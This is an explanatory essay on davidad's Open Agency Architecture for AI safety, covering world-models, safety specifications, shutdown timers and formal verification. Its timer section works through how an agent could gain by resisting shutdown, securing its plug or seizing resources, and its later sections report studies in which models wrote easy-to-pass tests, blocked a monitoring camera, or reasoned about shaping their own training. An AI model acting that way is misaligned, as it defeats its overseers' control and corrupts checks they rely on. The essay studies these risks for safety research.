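# The hypotheses behind davidad's Open Agency Architecture, and whether they hold

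## The 2022 plan and the four hypotheses it rests on

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for getting useful work out of an AI system too powerful to simply trust. Its users would build a formal model of how the world responds to actions, specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and have an AI search for a plan. The plan could take effect only after a computer had proved that, according to the model, it keeps the probability of those outcomes below an agreed limit. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as "davidad", set out the proposal on 20 December 2022 in a short post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

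davidad called the post an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that the thesis for his programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had made it largely outdated. It is also very terse. A fuller account came in April 2023 from Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which they based on conversations with davidad and which he proofread.

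### The question the plan answers

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could deploy a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it. davidad asks how people could best build an AI that ethically ends this period without adding catastrophic risks greater than those the world already faces. A harmless system that left others free to build a dangerous one would not meet this standard, nor would a system that stopped them but then did something worse.

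The criterion does not require an AI to share human values or to carry out whatever its operators specify. davidad treats both as possible subproblems but doubts that either is on the critical path, given how soon he expects very capable AI. He accepts that humanity will eventually need something more ambitious, and describes OAA as a compromise made necessary by short timelines and slow theoretical progress.

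Developers' standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Kolly and Segerie list among the plan's starting assumptions that neither RLHF nor a variant of it will be enough. davidad argued in *A list of core AI safety problems*, posted in August 2023, that training on ratings rewards whatever looks good to the raters. Once a system is far more capable than they are, an answer that fools them can be rated as highly as a good one, and a strong enough search for high ratings will find answers that fool them. Under OAA, people would still comment on simulated consequences, but only to discover safety requirements they had forgotten to write down, and the policy would not be trained to please them.

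Testing has a different weakness, because it covers only some of the situations a system can meet. A goal that looks right in all of those may turn out to be wrong in the next one, and only an argument about every situation can rule this out. davidad also makes something close to a worst-case assumption. Where many functions fit a training objective equally well, he supposes that training will produce the one with the worst implications for human survival. He granted in the comments to his list that RLHF seemed to have made GPT-4 "pretty corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction. But he thought this persona was "probably only superficial", and expected more of the optimization in larger models to go toward objectives that corrections during a conversation do not affect.

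Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its insides. A useful network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it, as a commenter told davidad, so human interpreters end up working with the parts they can read. A model checker, an algorithm that proves or refutes a property over all the behaviours a model allows, works with the entire network. If it proves a property, the property holds for the actual network, even if nobody can follow the proof. People would need to understand only the small program that verifies the proof.

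### From world-model to deployed policy

OAA separates three jobs that a single trained agent would do together: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. davidad's precedent is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan.

The name comes from Eric Drexler, and "agency" in it means an organization, more like an international body than a single agent. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already questioned picturing superintelligence as one rational mind, and proposed a collection of AI services instead. In *The Open Agency Model*, which he posted in February 2023, some models generate a range of plans, independent ones criticise and compare them, and others carry out bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them.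 His post appeared two months after davidad's, but the two had been colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kolly and Segerie credit Drexler's model with the name and many of the high-level ideas. Davidad adds the proof, whereas Drexler's agency makes imperfect alignment techniques more tolerant of faults and does not depend on a formal model of the world.

The plan begins with the world-model. AI services that davidad calls modellers would turn scientific data and human ideas into formal descriptions, piece by piece, leaving people with something like code review. The model has to span several scales. An ordinary room needs no molecular simulation, but if a robot is running a chemistry experiment there, in Kolly and Segerie's example, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Some modellers would specialise in generating trajectories (possible sequences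 of states and actions) that the current model allows but people find very surprising, since each may expose an error. A version-control system, like the ones programmers use, would record who had reviewed which piece, whom they defer to, and where they agree to disagree.

A second group of AI services, the elicitors, would help stakeholders express what they want in the formal language of the world-model. Here too, some services would look for problems by constructing trajectories that satisfy every requirement so far but that people would hate. According to Kolly and Segerie, most of the requirements are prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Others describe the task that is supposed to end the acute risk period.

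With both in place, reinforcement learning searches for a policy, which is a rule (here a neural network) that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. The search takes place inside the world-model, the central optimizer's only source of information. A verified simulator constructs pessimistic scenarios in which the current policy could go wrong and feeds them to the optimizer. The model checker then tries to prove bounds on how badly the policy can do against each safety requirement. If it succeeds, it produces a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check with little computation, even if the proof was hard to find.

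Different weightings of the stakeholders' wishes produce different policies. A bargaining solver would calculate how much each stakeholder values each policy, then pick one that can't be changed to benefit one stakeholder without making another worse off. The stakeholders would then get reports on this policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it by some collective procedure, perhaps a weighted vote. They could also examine the policy with interpretability tools or attack it in tests. davidad expects at least one of them to insist on some interpretability, even though the proof should make it unnecessary.

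The deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction. It leaves detailed perception and movement to narrow policies, each of which does one task for a short time, and it writes the reward functions used to train them. Kolly and Segerie suggest limiting the top-level policy to a week and the narrow ones to a minute. When the top-level policy reaches its time limit, people can delete it and repeat the earlier steps.

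### Credal sets and the worst case

Scientists often have several theories of the same thing and no principled way to assign them probabilities. This is Knightian uncertainty, and OAA represents it with a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. davidad calls such models infra-Bayesian, after Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's variant of the theory of credal sets.

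Suppose that two models of the world survive review. Under the first, a proposed policy has a 0.2% chance of causing serious harm, and under the second the chance is 1.5%. The stakeholders have set a limit of 1%. Someone who gives the models equal weight gets

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.85%

and the policy passes. If the second model has weight w, the average is 0.2% + w × 1.3%, which stays under the limit as long as w is below about 0.62. The verdict therefore turns on a number for which, by assumption, nobody has good grounds. With a credal set nobody has to choose w. The set contains both models and everything between them, the highest chance of harm in it is 1.5%, and the policy fails. In general the requirement is that

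P(harm under the policy) ≤ 1% for every distribution P in the set.

Mixing cannot raise the figure above that of the worst unmixed model, so in a case like this the checker only needs to check the two original models. The search would have to continue until it found a policy that stays within 1% under both.

This is stricter than averaging but much less strict than preparing for everything that could physically happen. Ordinary probabilities still apply within each model, so a policy is not rejected over a freak accident that has a negligible chance under all of them. The hope is that any harm from an unsafe policy that overseers might otherwise miss will be visible in at least one of the models, while some reasonable policy still passes in all of them. One commenter on davidad's post illustrated this balance with a toy task, putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to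 their cells but not their molecules. The theorem to prove would be that the policy does this, and has no other large-scale effect, with fairly high probability in all the models at once. The commenter thought that much of the plan depends on this balance, and that a minimal working example ought to exist if the balance is achievable. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

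### The four hypotheses

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can feasibly train a world-model that a group of humans fully understands and that covers enough of the important dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. The model must be purely descriptive, with no preferences built in. The group must understand it in the way humanity understands its existing science, where no one person needs to grasp the whole. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must take little enough compute to run that a policy can be trained inside it. davidad regards this hypothesis as more speculative than the MuZero precedent, since nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable, but as much more plausible than extracting what a finished agent knows from the agent itself. He expects the modelling to consist mostly of consolidating known science, and expects superhuman ingenuity to be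 needed in the planning step, which is closer to engineering. Every guarantee in the plan depends on this hypothesis, because the proof is about the model.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the list of forbidden outcomes ("deontic" means relating to duty and permission). Its first claim is that there is a set of human-understandable features of finite trajectories, each 0 when nothing is wrong and negative otherwise, such that keeping them all near 0 gives good reason to expect that humanity survives with its future intact. Its second claim is that technology within reach of known science can keep them there with high probability. davidad is optimistic largely because of attempts to formalize boundaries, the interfaces that separate a person or group from their surroundings. If no such list is sufficient, a policy could have a valid certificate and still cause a disaster that the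 list omits. The search will return no policy if a sufficient list exists but nothing can satisfy it. A footnote relaxes the scoring for an initial period while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, so that only the difference its own actions make to the features counts.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis consists of two claims. The first, a technical one, is that it could become feasible to train policies about which a formally verified checker can prove high-confidence bounds, relative to the world-model and the safety requirements. The checker would need help from very capable AI, but under the hypothesis this help may affect how much computation the check takes but never its correctness. Branch-and-bound algorithms show how that is possible. They split the space of situations into regions, compute a guaranteed bound on the harm in each, set aside the regions that are already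 safe enough, and split the rest again. An AI can choose where to split, and a bad choice, even a malicious one, wastes time but cannot make a dangerous region count as safe.

The second claim is that such proofs will arrive soon enough for switching to this method to be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition", judged by the preferences each member would have if well informed. The coalition is roughly a weighted majority of the people whose decisions about AI matter strategically. A checker that worked perfectly but came too late, or required more resources than those people would commit, would satisfy the first claim but would not end the acute risk period.

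davidad calls the last of the four a thesis, and says he is "pretty confident" of it. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that one can set time limits in reinforcement learning such that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning changes to the world that later people cannot undo. The mechanism is a kind of shutdown timer, after which nothing that happens affects the agent's reward. The plan relies on this for its second chances, since its authors expect to revise both the model and the list. How long the limit should be is left open: davidad's post mentions some number of decades for the top-level policy, to be weighed against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment, where Kolly and Segerie have a week.

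### If a hypothesis is false

The plan needs all four hypotheses to be true. davidad wrote in 2022 that he thought it would work if they were, and that each was quite plausible, at least compared with the assumptions behind other long-term hopes for AI safety. In the comments on his August 2023 list, he put the chance of OAA working in time at only about 30%. If the four hypotheses were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74% to yield that figure, though they are hardly independent.

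He also claimed that if any of the hypotheses fails, the failure will be detectable before deployment, and the attempt will turn out "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Much of the plan's appeal rests on this claim. It holds for the technical half of the model-checking hypothesis, because when the checker cannot prove a tight enough bound, there is no certificate, and the policy never leaves the secure computer on which the search took place. A gap in the world-model or in the list of forbidden outcomes would not be caught this way, because a policy can pass every proof against a model that leaves something out. The modellers and elicitors, whose job is to produce surprising and objectionable trajectories, would have to produce one that exposes the gap, and people would have to recognize the problem when they saw it.

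## Deontic sufficiency and time-bounded optimization: limiting what the AI may do and for how long

A proof certificate covers only the outcomes that people have listed as forbidden. According to the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, a list that people can write and understand could still cover enough to keep humanity safe. Kolly and Segerie relay davidad's analogy that you can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. This limit forbids some harmless loud concerts and doesn't distinguish good music from bad. It works because hearing damage depends mostly on sound pressure, which is easy to measure.

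For existential safety, the list has to consist of such quantities, and keeping them all near 0 has to make humanity's survival likely. The quantities have to cover a whole trajectory because, as davidad noted in *A list of core AI safety problems*, if the score depended only on the final state, a good outcome could justify any means.

### Boundaries as safety features

davidad hopes that boundaries can do for survival what decibels do for hearing. The mathematics comes from Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which defines the boundary of a living thing as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest: to someone who knows the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a distillation of Critch's post, introduces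 the idea with two chains of cause and effect, a person and an environment, each influencing its own future, with the boundary between them.

Critch divides the boundary into a passive part P, through which the environment E acts on the interior V, and an active part A, through which the interior acts on the environment. For a person, the senses would belong to P and the muscles to A. The leakage inward at time t is the conditional mutual information

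I(V and A at t+1 ; E at t | V, A and P at t).

This measures how much knowing the environment helps predict the person's next state when the person's present state and passive boundary, P, are already known. It is 0 if all outside influence arrives through P. The word "approximate" is there because real boundaries leak a little.

A safety feature could then penalize large breaches. In tweets from August 2022, collected in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), davidad imagined a "night watchman" AI that provides only a baseline of security. Its score depends only on the citizen who suffers the worst boundary violation, so it cannot offset one person's injury with small benefits to a million others.

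Such features would cover violence and pandemics, where something harmful gets in from outside. They would not cover cancer, which develops inside the blanket, and an AI that intervened against it would itself cross the boundary. davidad accepts this omission, since the list only has to make survival likely. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agreed that boundaries alone would not be enough for safety. The list would also need entries for things like clean air and clean water.

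The definition has gaps. A blanket drawn around fixed regions of space cannot easily follow a grasshopper that might hop either way. The leakage also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to different histories, so one researcher who had worked with the measure argued that boundaries should be defined by what happens under interventions.

Consent is another problem. In davidad's example, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, even though the patient had agreed to the operation. Critch's "boundary protocols", rules by which people can open their boundaries to others, would solve this, but in February 2024 davidad did not see how to fill in the mathematics. A commenter on the dialogue asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon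 dioxide and many people serve alcohol. People would have to settle such cases by convention, as they do now through laws.

### Objections to a short list

Even a good list of catastrophes is of little use if people cannot tell that it is good. A commenter on davidad's 2022 post argued that people judge formal statements badly once they run to a few hundred lines, and asked why the plan should not use people's informal judgement of outcomes directly. davidad replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that increasingly formal laws have done much to reduce harm. He hopes the right concepts will turn out to be compact, and cites Google's codebase, where by his account at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because programmers also find errors by running the code, whereas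 a missing entry in a list of catastrophes can be found safely only in simulation.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. One commenter on davidad's August 2023 list described a catastrophe in which AI-powered persuasion drives everyone effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify it formally without first settling what people value or what counts as good reasoning. Under Critch's measure, for example, even a ruinous argument may not count as leakage, because speech reaches a person through the ears, which are part of the passive boundary.

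davidad's answer does not rely on a definition of manipulation. The AI in the box would never argue with people about values. It could only submit a policy with a proof that the policy meets the specification, which people would have drafted earlier with assistants no smarter than themselves. Two further provisions are meant to stop the policy from manipulating people once it is deployed. The score penalizes divergence from the status quo, meaning the trajectory on which no powerful AI acts. The world-model also leaves human decisions highly uncertain, in the Knightian sense that credal sets represent. If the model cannot predict how people will respond to a speech, then in the worst case the speech moves them far from the status quo, and the surest way to keep the divergence small is to leave them alone. davidad conceded that someone could deliberately replace this with a detailed model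 of how nervous systems respond to language, and treats that as misuse for governance to prevent.

The same commenter then asked how to define divergence so that the AI can still achieve anything, since all its useful actions will have butterfly effects on human lives. Another reader suggested that the AI might not need propaganda if the coalition had already agreed to follow its plans, but admitted that this was not a direct answer. The question seems to me the right one, and nobody could test the reply without first having a working definition of divergence.

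It matters more because ending the acute risk period is itself a large change. A commenter warned that proposals of this kind risk playing "shell games" with the source of such large effects, moving the dangerous ability from one component to another without making it safe. In reply, davidad placed the ability in the planning step, where the specification and the model checker constrain it. During the initial building phase, the AI is scored only on the difference it makes. If 100 people in a region would die violently during construction whatever the AI did, and the construction causes two more such deaths, the AI is scored on those two. Later it would be scored on all violent deaths, including those it merely failed to prevent.

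Without the exemption, no policy could pass at the start, because the world already contains violence that no AI can stop in a day. But the exemption makes whether a policy passes depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. The specification must also allow the AI to build on a planetary scale while a penalty keeps it close to the status quo. davidad would have governments negotiate the objectives internationally. That could give such a project legitimacy, but somebody would still have to specify in the formal language which changes the agreement permits.

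It is also unclear how long a partial list would suffice. Kolly and Segerie describe davidad as optimistic about finding requirements that keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution is available, but warn that relying on them for decades could be risky while the AI exerts so much influence. Commenting on their passage *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one reader went further, arguing that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety and that an AI which merely respected boundaries could still lead humanity into a dystopia. The plan addresses this by revising the list often. A few weeks is therefore much more defensible than the "some number of decades" in davidad's own post, but deontic sufficiency then depends on the AI actually stopping when its time is up.

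### Problems with one best answer

By 2026, davidad was describing something much narrower. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host asked him what would be technically possible if the world paused to do this properly. He answered that one could make a safety case for applications where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard in that context. A superintelligence would stay in a container and solve only problems that have a unique answer.

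His example is a protective mask with a given cost, weight and filtering efficiency. Many designs would meet those requirements, and an AI free to choose among them could use its choice to smuggle out information, such as a message engraved in the surface. If 1,024 designs qualify, the choice can carry 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The remedy is a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers that nobody cares about for their own sake, starting with, say, the smoothest shape and then the most uniform curvature. If the first tiebreaker leaves eight designs, the choice can carry only 3 bits, and once one design is left, it can carry none. The AI must also prove, relative to the world-model, that its answer is the single best one, leaving it to decide only whether to answer.

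This removes most of the room for manipulation, and a badly chosen tiebreaker should only make the mask slightly worse. But if the hazard specification is wrong, the single best mask under it can still be poisonous. So davidad still requires that people be able to audit the specification, which is far easier for a mask than for the future of humanity.

This approach restricts AI to tasks for which someone could write such a specification. davidad guessed that these tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP, but gave no calculation. He called that a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could do. The restriction also supports a different claim from the one he made in 2022. A world that used superintelligence only for such problems might be safe, but solving them does not by itself stop someone else from deploying an unsafe system.

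### A timer instead of a button

davidad had worked out the timer on 9 December 2022, eleven days before he published OAA. An agent earns reward for its task until a deadline. If it has not shut down by then, it receives a penalty larger than everything it could have gained.

For example, a robot might fold laundry for 10 minutes and earn a point for each minute of folding. davidad's formula sets the penalty for failing to shut down on time at C times the largest possible gain, where C is greater than 1. With C = 100, the penalty is 1,000 points. An optimal agent then shuts down on time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, here 99%, provided that some available policy is certain to shut down. If the robot spent a minute disabling the switch that will turn it off at minute 10, it would lose a point for the missed folding, and another 1,000 if the attempt succeeded.

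Before the deadline, however, the robot can gain by resisting shutdown or taking resources. Suppose somebody will unplug it at minute 2 with probability p, and it can prevent this by spending those first two minutes securing its plug. Securing the plug gives 8 points for certain, and folding from the start gives 2 + 8(1 − p) on average, so resisting scores higher once p exceeds 25%. Taking resources can raise its score even if nobody threatens to unplug it. If the robot spends 3 minutes commandeering a second machine that doubles its speed, it scores 7 × 2 = 14 points instead of 10.

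In general, a seizure that takes time d and doubles the rate of reward pays over a horizon T if

2(T − d) > T, or T > 2d.

A takeover that takes a day would not benefit an agent with ten minutes, but it would benefit one with a week. An agent with twenty years would benefit even from a takeover that takes nine years.

The mechanism is a deadline rather than a shutdown button because the deadline arrives whatever the agent does. People press a button when they see something wrong, and an agent can gain by preventing or provoking that decision unless it is exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But with a deadline, the operators have no say between deployment and the deadline itself, and davidad accepted a commenter's point that this is hardly corrigibility at all.

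OAA uses the timer at two levels. A low-level policy runs for a minute, after which the top-level policy automatically decides whether to redeploy it. When the top-level policy's own time runs out, people decide whether to redeploy it. The timer mainly protects against a takeover at the lower level, where a minute leaves little time for one. At the top level, davidad cautions that any combination of time and available actions sufficient to save the world would also be sufficient to take control of it. Over a week or several decades, the deadline will not prevent a takeover, so the list of forbidden outcomes and the proof have to.

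A deadline also doesn't make an agent avoid lock-in, because the agent is indifferent to what happens after it. A time-limited builder, for example, has no reason to object to a skyscraper that will collapse the day after the builder's reward stops. The safety features would have to cover a longer period than the reward does. A commenter added that other agents may have no deadline, so the laundry robot could create a long-lived successor that gathers resources, and trade those future resources with them for help with the folding now. davidad agreed and added trade to his list of caveats.

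Another commenter pointed out that an agent unsure whether it has shut down may want to keep some influence to finish the job. davidad thought a moderate penalty would not make it worth building a successor for this. The commenter replied that an agent with its task done and half a day left has nothing better to do. davidad then suggested that such an agent might minimize something like its energy use once it had reached the maximum score.

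### What a trained network pursues

All of this concerns the optimal policy under the reward. Training only approximates that policy, and a network that behaved well in training might pursue a goal with no deadline in an unfamiliar situation. davidad acknowledges this risk and relies on formal verification to rule it out.

There is some evidence that shortening the horizon changes what models learn. *MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests a stricter limit than davidad's. Its method rewards each step separately, so that success at a later step cannot reinforce an earlier one, and has an overseer judge whether the step looks useful for the future. In one of three settings, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded it when the program passed, and it learned to write tests that were easy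 to pass, which it did not do under the new method. In a small gridworld, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera monitoring it in order to collect extra reward, but the short-horizon agent did not. These tasks are very short or very simple, and the overseer has to supply the foresight that the agent lacks.

More recent evidence points the other way. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research, found this while reviewing standard behavioural tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the environments where it happened did not mention training. In some cases the model reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely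 later, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" (reasoning about how a test works or what it rewards) during reinforcement learning. OpenAI observed so much metagaming in one of its models that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

GLM-5.3 was not trained with davidad's penalty, and it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. But reinforcement learning on language models ordinarily scores each episode separately, so nothing that happens after an episode affects its reward. The model still sometimes took later consequences into account. A reward that ignores everything after a deadline is therefore weak evidence that the trained policy will ignore it too, and the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, the one davidad was most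 confident of, depends on the model checker as much as the rest of the plan does.

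## Scientific sufficiency and model-checking feasibility: modelling the world and proving a policy safe in it

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis and the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis are in tension because detail that makes the world-model more accurate usually makes proofs about it harder.

### What the world-model has to contain

Kolly and Segerie compare the model to a combination of Google Earth, Grand Theft Auto and the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. The model has to span many scales because harm involves processes at many scales. A chemical leak, for example, starts with reactions between molecules, spreads through a building's ventilation, and does more or less damage depending on how quickly people leave. Each scale needs its own theory, and the model must specify how these theories fit together.

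Completeness is the first difficulty Kolly and Segerie list. They think the model can stop at quantum chemistry and leave out deeper physics, because a policy that passes the check would be too cautious to try risky physics experiments or to interfere with those at CERN. But this works only if the model marks where its physics stops applying. If it contains no law under which an unfamiliar experiment could go wrong, the checker will approve the experiment. They concede that credal sets do not help with possibilities nobody has thought of, and say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilization the model would need to include.

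The next difficulty is formalization, since most scientific knowledge is not in a form a computer can calculate with. Under the plan, AI would go through about 2 million papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. One proposed first step used PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. A language model would describe existing PRISM models in English, then be trained on those pairs in reverse so that it learned to turn English into PRISM.

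The pieces also need a common language. A physicist describes a fluid with differential equations, while an engineer may describe a machine that breaks down at random with a Markov chain, in which a system jumps between states with given probabilities. davidad wanted one framework for seven such formalisms, and looked for it in category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another. The framework also had to be infra-Bayesian, and Kolly and Segerie knew of no one who had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. They could not tell whether training a policy in such a simulation would be computationally feasible, and advised working on this question and the common language before going much deeper into the plan.

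Experts from many fields would then have to review the result. Kosoy claimed that only three people fully understood the posts in which she and Appel set out infra-Bayesianism. Software can hide some of the mathematics, as AlgebraicJulia tries to do for category theory, but reviewers would still have to understand what a piece of the model implies.

davidad agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reader who later reviewed Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, davidad imagined many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the model with AI assistance. At $100,000 per person, 5,000 scientists would cost $500 million a year and 200,000 would cost $20 billion, which is more than the collider cost to build. The estimate is thus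 plausible only at the lower end of his own range, or if AI makes each scientist's part very short.

### A basis for proofs

On The Cognitive Revolution, davidad explained that the model contains scientific assumptions from which someone can prove claims such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1%". It does not have to forecast what will happen. He says people often misunderstand the model as a simulator, like a very realistic video game. That would make the hypothesis look hopeless, since no simulation can follow the weather for years.

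Such a proof could use assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving something about each part of a system on stated assumptions about the other parts, and then showing that the other parts satisfy them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ocean has three regions. A storm model guarantees that, while the sea stays below a certain temperature, the chance of a hurricane in any one region is at most 20%, whatever is happening in the other two. The chance of three at once is then at most

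0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

An ocean model guarantees that the sea exceeds that temperature with probability at most 0.1%. Adding the two bounds gives 0.9%, which is under the limit, and the calculation doesn't require simulating a storm.

The bound depends mostly on the condition that the 20% holds whatever happens elsewhere. Without it, the three hurricanes might always arrive together, and the best bound would be about 20%. Parts of the real world also affect each other in both directions. Hurricanes stir and cool the sea, so the ocean model's guarantee may depend on an assumption about storms. To avoid circular reasoning, the proof then has to move forward in time, using at each moment only what it has established for earlier ones.

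davidad expects people to be able to find the assumptions because good scientific theories are short. Good engineering designs are not: a graphics processor has billions of components. He therefore expects solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they are safe, to be incomprehensibly complex, but to rest on assumptions that the scientific community can just about understand. Physicists have also tested their theories at energies and lengths far beyond anything that affects infrastructure.

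This is a good argument for a power grid or an aircraft. It is much weaker for a war or a pandemic, whose course depends on how people behave, which no short theory predicts. In 2026 davidad's examples were supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids, and the argument is strong for most of these. However, the 2022 plan needed a model good enough to end the acute risk period.

A powerful AI might also work out that the world differs from the best human theory, and exploit the difference. davidad acknowledged this in 2022, but his intuition was that there are few such cases, because existing data can't settle most open questions in physics, even for a much better reasoner.

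The assumptions have to be explicit, but the proofs can use neural networks. For example, the equation for a fluid can be written in one line but is very hard to solve. If a network proposes a solution, a checker can calculate how far it is from satisfying the equation, which is easier than finding the solution. Bounding the distance from the true solution also requires a proof that small errors stay small, which is difficult for turbulent flow.

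### How a checker proves something about a network

The basic technique is to follow ranges through a network instead of single values. For example, a controller with two neurons might take as input a machine's position error x, which lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The motor speed is the sum of their outputs and must never exceed 1.5. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so a first calculation bounds the speed at 2, which is above the limit. The bound is loose because it ignores that the two neurons are never active together.

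Branch-and-bound can tighten the bound. If the checker splits the range at 0, one neuron is off in each half, the speed cannot exceed 1, and the proof is complete. If an AI suggests splitting at 0.9 instead, the region from −1 to 0.9 gets a bound of 1.9, and the checker has to split again. The poor suggestion only makes the proof take longer. The certificate is the final list of regions. A small trusted program can recompute the bound for each region and confirm that the regions cover the whole range, without repeating the search for good splits.

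With n such neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Larger networks can be verified because most neurons do not switch if the input varies only a little. Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that the best methods could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022.

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with a fast method for calculating bounds that runs on graphics processors, and it can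 handle transformers, the type of network behind language models. Ladner and colleagues still write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

Neuron counts are also a poor measure of progress toward OAA, because the difficulty depends heavily on what one wants to prove. A typical competition problem is to prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels of one particular image change slightly. OAA needs a bound on what a policy does over a long series of actions, in every situation the world-model allows. In 2023 researchers could check trained agents only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie were uncertain whether this could scale up within a few years. The hypothesis would hold even without a checker that works on any network, as long as developers can train capable policies in a way that makes them provable.

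The competition also exposed a gap between a network's mathematical definition and its behavior on a computer. Many verification tools reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. An input that breaks a rule by a tiny margin may therefore break it on one machine and not on another. The organizers now test every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, and acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation. davidad's claim that a proved property holds for the actual network is correct only if the proof covers the arithmetic the deployed computer performs.

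*TorchLean* (2026) addresses part of this problem by defining a network and the method for verifying it within Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every proof. Its test cases include a neural controller and networks that model physical systems. For the physical models, it bounds how far the network departs from the system's equations. That is close to what davidad wants from networks inside a proof.

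### Certificates that a network learns

Tracking the range of states a policy could reach over time takes a lot of computation, because that range tends to grow at each step. A better-designed certificate can reduce a claim about the whole future to a condition on a single step. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to serve as such certificates for digital circuits.

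One of their examples is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties. To prove that it will always become full again, they need a number that falls at every clock tick until the buffer is full. Just after the buffer has been full, the number is 14. It falls by 1 per tick and reaches 1 when the buffer is next full. Because the number cannot fall forever, the buffer must eventually become full again.

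The method trains a network on random runs of the circuit to output a number with this property. A solver then searches all possible single steps for one where the number doesn't fall as it should. If it finds one, the method adds that step to the training data and retrains the network. If there is none, the property is proved for every possible run, however long, and the proof doesn't depend on the training being reliable.

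The method completed 93% of 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The best commercial tool completed 80%, and two leading academic tools completed 60% and 29%. The networks had hidden layers of only eight and five neurons. Training usually took less than five minutes, and on 97% of tasks training was faster than the check. On one design, a controller for VGA displays, the method failed all ten tasks because training got stuck, while the commercial tool completed all ten. These failures were harmless in that they produced no proof rather than a false one.

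OAA needs probabilities as well, and there is a standard certificate for those. It is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and satisfies

expected value of B after the next step ≤ B now

for every distribution in the credal set. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the value of B at the start. If B starts at 0.01, the policy meets a limit of 1%, and the checker has only had to examine single steps. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) sets out the general pattern, in which a proof rule states the conditions and a learned function satisfies them, and applies it to models of physical systems under computer control.

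Language models can also help verify circuits. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small language model, proposes simplified versions of statements in a circuit design. A solver accepts only those that still allow everything the original could do, and the model checker then works on the simplified circuit. A simplification that allows too much only makes the proof harder to find.

These results support davidad's claim that AI can speed up a checker without being trusted. But the correct model of a circuit is its design, which the engineers already have, and nobody has a comparable document for a city.

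### From the model to the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes four levels in *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. He considers each gap between adjacent levels a substantial difficulty for all formal methods. The verification tools above narrow the gap between specification and implementation, but not the gap between implementation and reality.

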